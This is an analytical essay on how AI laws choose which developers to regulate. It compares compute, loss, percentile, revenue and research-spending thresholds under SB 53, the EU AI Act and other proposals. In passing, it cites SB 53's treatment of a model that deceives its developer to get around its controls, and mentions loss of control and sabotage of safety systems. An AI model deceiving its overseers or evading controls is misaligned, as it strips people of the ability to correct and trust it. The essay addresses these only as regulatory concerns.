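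The chart plots loss against date, so it does not test the link between compute and loss. Under a standard scaling law, loss approaches a floor, and each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining distance. If compute grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore fall by a little less each year. For loss to fall faster, OpenAI must have increased compute much more quickly than before, used it more efficiently, or both. The old relationship may still hold if the cause was extra compute. But if the cause was efficiency, a model trained on 10^26 FLOP is now more capable than one trained on the same compute used to be, and models below a fixed threshold pose more risk. Researchers would need the training compute of each model to tell these causes apart.

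gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that both causes contributed. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and caught up on compute. The measurement itself may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small sample of code.

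The link between loss and capability also looks loose. Two broad capability indexes did not show the same break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss reflects better data and algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but developers can measure it only once training is under way. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that if companies agreed to limit pre-training loss, they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning for progress.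 A compute threshold that counted only pre-training would create the same incentive.

### A moving threshold and a risk index

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a relative one, under which regulators would rank models each year and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. The European Union similarly counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages. Regulators would always have some current models to examine, which would help them build expertise. They could also rank biological models separately from general-purpose ones.

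A percentile threshold, such as the top 10% of models by training compute, would require a reliable list of all the models released each year, including those from developers that the law would otherwise leave alone. Regulators would also need to decide what counts as a separate model. Suppose developers release 100 large models and 900 small ones in a year, so the top 10% consists of the 100 large models. If the number of small models then grows to 2,900, the top 10% includes 300 models, 200 of them small, and the regulator's workload triples even though the number of large models hasn't changed. Developers would also need to know the cutoff before they start training, so regulators would have to base it on the previous year's models. Finally, a percentile shows only how models compare with one another, so regulators would examine the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous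 or none were.

Hooker also wants the ranking to use an index that combines compute with other measures. Governments would first name the risks that concern them and then choose tests for those risks, such as tests of biological knowledge if they fear biological weapons. They could add a measure of general performance and revise the index as their concerns changed.

The result would depend heavily on how the index combined its measures. Suppose it averaged a model's percentile for compute with its percentile on a biology test. A small model at the 40th percentile for compute and the 99th for biology would score 69.5. A large multilingual model at the 95th percentile for compute and the 50th for biology would score 72.5 and rank as riskier. Regulators could avoid this by examining any model that scored very high on a single measure, but they would then have more models to examine.

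An index that includes test scores would also have the drawbacks that led Heim and Koessler to reject capability evaluations as a first filter. It is more practical as a second stage for models that have already crossed a low compute threshold, or as a way for officials to decide whether the rules should also cover a model below it. The EU AI Act already provides something similar for that decision. Under Annex XIII, the European Commission must consider criteria including a model's size, data, compute, capabilities and number of users. The criteria have no fixed weights, so officials have to judge each model individually.

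## Revenue and research spending as triggers, and the laboratories revenue can miss

A company's revenue doesn't depend on how regulators count a model's operations, so a revenue threshold avoids most of the counting problems of compute thresholds. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for revenue thresholds on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. The firm invests in AI startups, so it gains when laws exempt them, and the article's stated aim is to find a threshold that spares "Little Tech".

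Appenzeller and Perault begin with training cost, the measure in SB 1047's $100 million test. Several companies may pay for the same AI model. Suppose one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and releases the result, and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning it. The second developer's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether pre-training counts, and that developer may not know the larger figure.

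Their real example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 70B on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that the research behind the examples cost millions. All the related research and development at both companies cost about $1 billion. A law based on training cost would have to specify which of these figures counts. They also estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts. If a law counted these earlier costs, a $100 million threshold could cover startups that raised large sums to keep pace with bigger rivals.

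Revenue is a single figure for the whole company, and a company with high sales can hire lawyers and accountants. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low cutoff would still catch startups, and they criticize a Colorado proposal that set the cutoff at $5 million. They mention cutoffs of $100 billion and $550 billion from other bills but do not settle on a figure.

This argument is about regulatory burden and gives no reason to think that companies with higher revenue build more dangerous models. California added its revenue test for the same purpose. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the test was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic went further in a letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the Assembly Committee's September analysis, and described smaller companies as "less likely to develop powerful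 models". That may be true of small companies in general, but SB 53's revenue test affects only developers that have already crossed 10^26 FLOP.

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a company can afford. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledge that training is so expensive that a company with substantial sales may have little money to spare. Conversely, a laboratory with $1 billion from investors can pay for lawyers before it has any customers.

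### Revenue under Heim and Koessler's tests

The ratings below apply Heim and Koessler's tests to a revenue threshold like SB 53's, which counts the previous year's gross revenue for a company and its affiliates. Heim and Koessler did not rate revenue themselves.

| Test | Rating for revenue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Low | Sales may rise with the number of users, but they reveal little about what a model can do |
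| Ease of measurement | High | Companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities |
| Difficulty of circumvention | Medium | Counting affiliates prevents simple splitting, but a laboratory can delay sales or give its model away |
| Available before development | Yes | The company knows last year's figure |
| Available before deployment | Yes | The same figure applies |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Medium | Listed companies publish accounts, but many AI developers are private |
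| Correlation with cost | Medium | Large sellers can usually afford large models, but so can some laboratories with no sales |
| Need for frequent updates | Low | A fixed dollar amount does not go out of date when algorithms improve |

Revenue does well on the practical tests, but it correlates less strongly with risk than compute does, and Heim and Koessler rated compute's correlation medium. Revenue is therefore a poor way to choose which models to examine, but a better way to decide how much paperwork a company can handle.

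*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, similarly advises legislators to choose a threshold that fits their purpose. It recommends revenue or headcount for protecting startups, and test results for preventing the misuse of dangerous capabilities. It also warns that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. If a private laboratory reported revenue of $480 million, the state would need to see its accounts to verify the figure.

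### Powerful models without sales

Bommasani and colleagues also caution against generic thresholds based on a company's characteristics. Small companies can build influential and risky models, and such thresholds may cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage when they asked for changes to SB 53 and argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". The trade groups' members include large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had to follow the same rules.

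Both the report and the trade groups cite DeepSeek as an example of a small but important developer. The example is a better argument against thresholds in general than against revenue thresholds in particular, because the European and American compute thresholds would also have missed DeepSeek's V3 model. According to DeepSeek, V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

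A revenue threshold misses a laboratory that crosses the compute threshold before it sells anything. *More on SB 53*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that a model above 10^26 FLOP "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post considers the risks small and the law too costly, but argues that an exemption based on revenue makes little sense if the legislature is worried about what models can do.

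Such laboratories can raise a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. It announced $1 billion from investors that September and reportedly raised another $2 billion in April 2025. It had no product on sale at either date. It had not published its training compute, so outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed any legal compute threshold. But it could have afforded a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 would cost about $70 million.

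### What the lower tier leaves out

SB 53 applies in part to pre-revenue laboratories. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the rules on transparency reports and whistleblowers cover every developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers all of these developers. But most of the law's requirements apply only above both the compute and revenue thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A pre-revenue laboratory is therefore exempt from the requirements for a safety framework, risk summaries and an anonymous staff channel, and from the fines.

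The gap is widest when a laboratory keeps its model to itself. The bill requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research therefore has no report to publish. Because its revenue is below the threshold, it also has no duty to send the state summaries of internal risks.

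Incident reports would not fill much of this gap, because California might not receive one from the laboratory until somebody was hurt. Under the bill's definition, the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

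The whistleblower rules may be the strongest protection left at a laboratory that faces no fines. *More on SB 53* criticizes them for letting employees obtain court orders on weak evidence and for barring courts from suspending those orders during an appeal. These provisions give safety staff an unusually strong means of enforcement, but they work only if an employee notices a danger and is willing to report it.

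Regulating an unreleased model more lightly makes some sense, because outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal it. But theft, sabotage by staff and loss of control are still possible, and a safety framework is supposed to address these risks.

### Free models, fast growth and accounting

Revenue is also a poor measure of risk for developers that give their models away. If a startup releases a model's weights, millions of people can use it without paying, and the startup cannot recall it if it proves dangerous. A guide to an earlier draft of the bill, *sb 53 faqs*, says the same rules apply whether or not a developer releases its weights. It presents the revenue threshold, set at $100 million in that draft, as a protection for small open-source developers. The final threshold of $500 million extended that protection to larger companies. Meta's revenue is well above $500 million, but most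 of it comes from advertising.

A company that does sell its model may pass the revenue threshold long before the law moves it to the higher tier. Suppose a laboratory with no previous sales releases its first model in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. Under SB 53's prior-year test, it remains in the lower tier until January 2028. A law could instead count revenue from the most recent four quarters, or require a developer to comply within a few months of passing the threshold.

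Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 20%. The developer reports $600 million in revenue if it counts the full price and $480 million if it counts only its own share, so the accounting method determines its tier.

### Counting research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending trigger, which would impose legal duties on developers whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. The trigger would cover a laboratory with a budget that large before it sold anything. Because planned spending counts, the duties could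 apply in the year the money is spent instead of the year after.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as part of a wider case for regulating companies instead of models. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug stays the same once it is on the market. They supervise many banks and insurers as whole companies, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like finance. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Neither danger depends on how much compute a model used. A law aimed at companies also doesn't have to define when an updated model counts as new, since it can require regular reports on everything the company is building.

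The a16z argument about assigning costs has little force against a spending trigger, which counts what a company itself spent, not what every contributor to a model spent. Appenzeller and Perault's other objection, which does apply, is that small developers have to spend heavily to compete and would be held back if that spending caused them to be treated as large companies. But a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research can afford lawyers and auditors, whether the money comes from customers or investors.

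Research spending is harder to define than revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers work meant to produce models with a wide range of abilities, at or above the level of typical human thinking. Ordinary financial accounts have no such category, so a company near the threshold could describe some of this research as product development. Regulators would also have to examine internal budgets to find out what the company planned to spend.

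Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models. The leading companies may change slowly, but the compute that $1 billion buys changes quickly. If operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, as an estimate cited by Heim and Koessler suggests, a laboratory just below the trigger could train with about twice as much compute two years later on the same budget. A developer could also cross the American compute threshold while spending a small fraction of what would activate this trigger.

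### Subsidiaries and danger behind the frontier

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spent $600 million would all fall below a $1 billion trigger, although they spent $1.8 billion together. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company they use to evade the law, and banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies. They also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to spot.

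Outsourcing is harder for a revenue trigger to cover because an independent contractor is not a subsidiary, so its client's revenue would not count toward the contractor's. *More on SB 53* warns that size thresholds favour large companies that pay smaller, exempt ones to do the regulated work. A spending trigger could cover the client if the law counted payments to contractors as research spending.

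Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about dangerous models behind the frontier. If many developers could cheaply build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law covering only the biggest spenders would not be enough. They think the biggest spenders would still need their own rules, because some dangers will appear first or most severely in the most advanced systems. If only a few smaller firms were building the dangerous models, legislators could write separate rules for them.

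If such models spread widely, governments might restrict who can own or use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, partly with advanced AI, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the wider problem. Revenue and compute thresholds don't solve it either, since a small company's model that is cheap to train can fall below both.

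### Combining the tests

Lawmakers can also combine compute and spending tests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its rules would apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it releases. A laboratory with no revenue that met both tests would therefore have the same duties as an established company, even if it never released a model.

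Requiring both tests creates a small gap. If the price of compute has fallen as Heim and Koessler's figures imply, $100 million could buy about 3 x 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. A developer that did only one training run of 2 x 10^26 operations might then meet the compute test but not the spending test. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

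New York's original RAISE Act used a spending test that covered developers whether or not they had sales. The 2026 amendments replaced that test with California's two tiers, and laboratories with no revenue yet lost most of their duties.

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP and have either high AI revenue or high research spending. Including research spending as an alternative to revenue closes much of the gap in SB 53. A laboratory above the compute threshold would be covered even with no sales if it spends over $1 billion a year on research, and a company with high AI revenue would still be covered if it spent less.

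Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that compute, revenue and spending thresholds are common because they are easier to administer than capability tests and more predictable for companies. They suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, so that a specialized but dangerous system could be covered even if its general abilities were weak. This would also cover more harmless developers, and one remedy they discuss is letting regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions.

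### Four invented developers

The table applies five tests to four invented developers. Revenue and research spending are annual, and the figures stay the same from year to year.

| | Established developer | Pre-revenue laboratory | Startup | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model's training compute | 5 x 10^26 FLOP | 2 x 10^26 FLOP | 5 x 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Revenue | $10 billion | None | $30 million | $50 billion |
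| AI research spending | $8 billion | $1.5 billion | $50 million | $200 million |
| **Over 10^25 FLOP** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Over 10^26 FLOP** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Over $500 million in revenue** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **SB 53's upper tier** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Over $1 billion in research spending** | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A revenue threshold alone covers the retailer, whose small model may only forecast demand for shoes, and misses the laboratory, whose model was trained with twice the compute of the American threshold. SB 53's compute test excludes the retailer, but its revenue test leaves the laboratory in the lower tier. Both compute thresholds and the spending trigger cover the established developer and the laboratory but not the retailer, as would Anthropic's combined test.

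Small changes to the example show how spending and compute can diverge. If the laboratory's budget were $750 million, the laboratory would fall below the spending trigger even with the same model. If the retailer used part of its $200 million budget to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would immediately enter SB 53's upper tier, because its store sales count as revenue, but it would still fall below the spending trigger.

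Suppose the established developer also trains a biology model with 10^24 FLOP. SB 53's framework rules apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so they would not cover the biology model. Rules for the whole company, like those Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, could cover it. If the startup trained the same model, none of the five tests would cover it.
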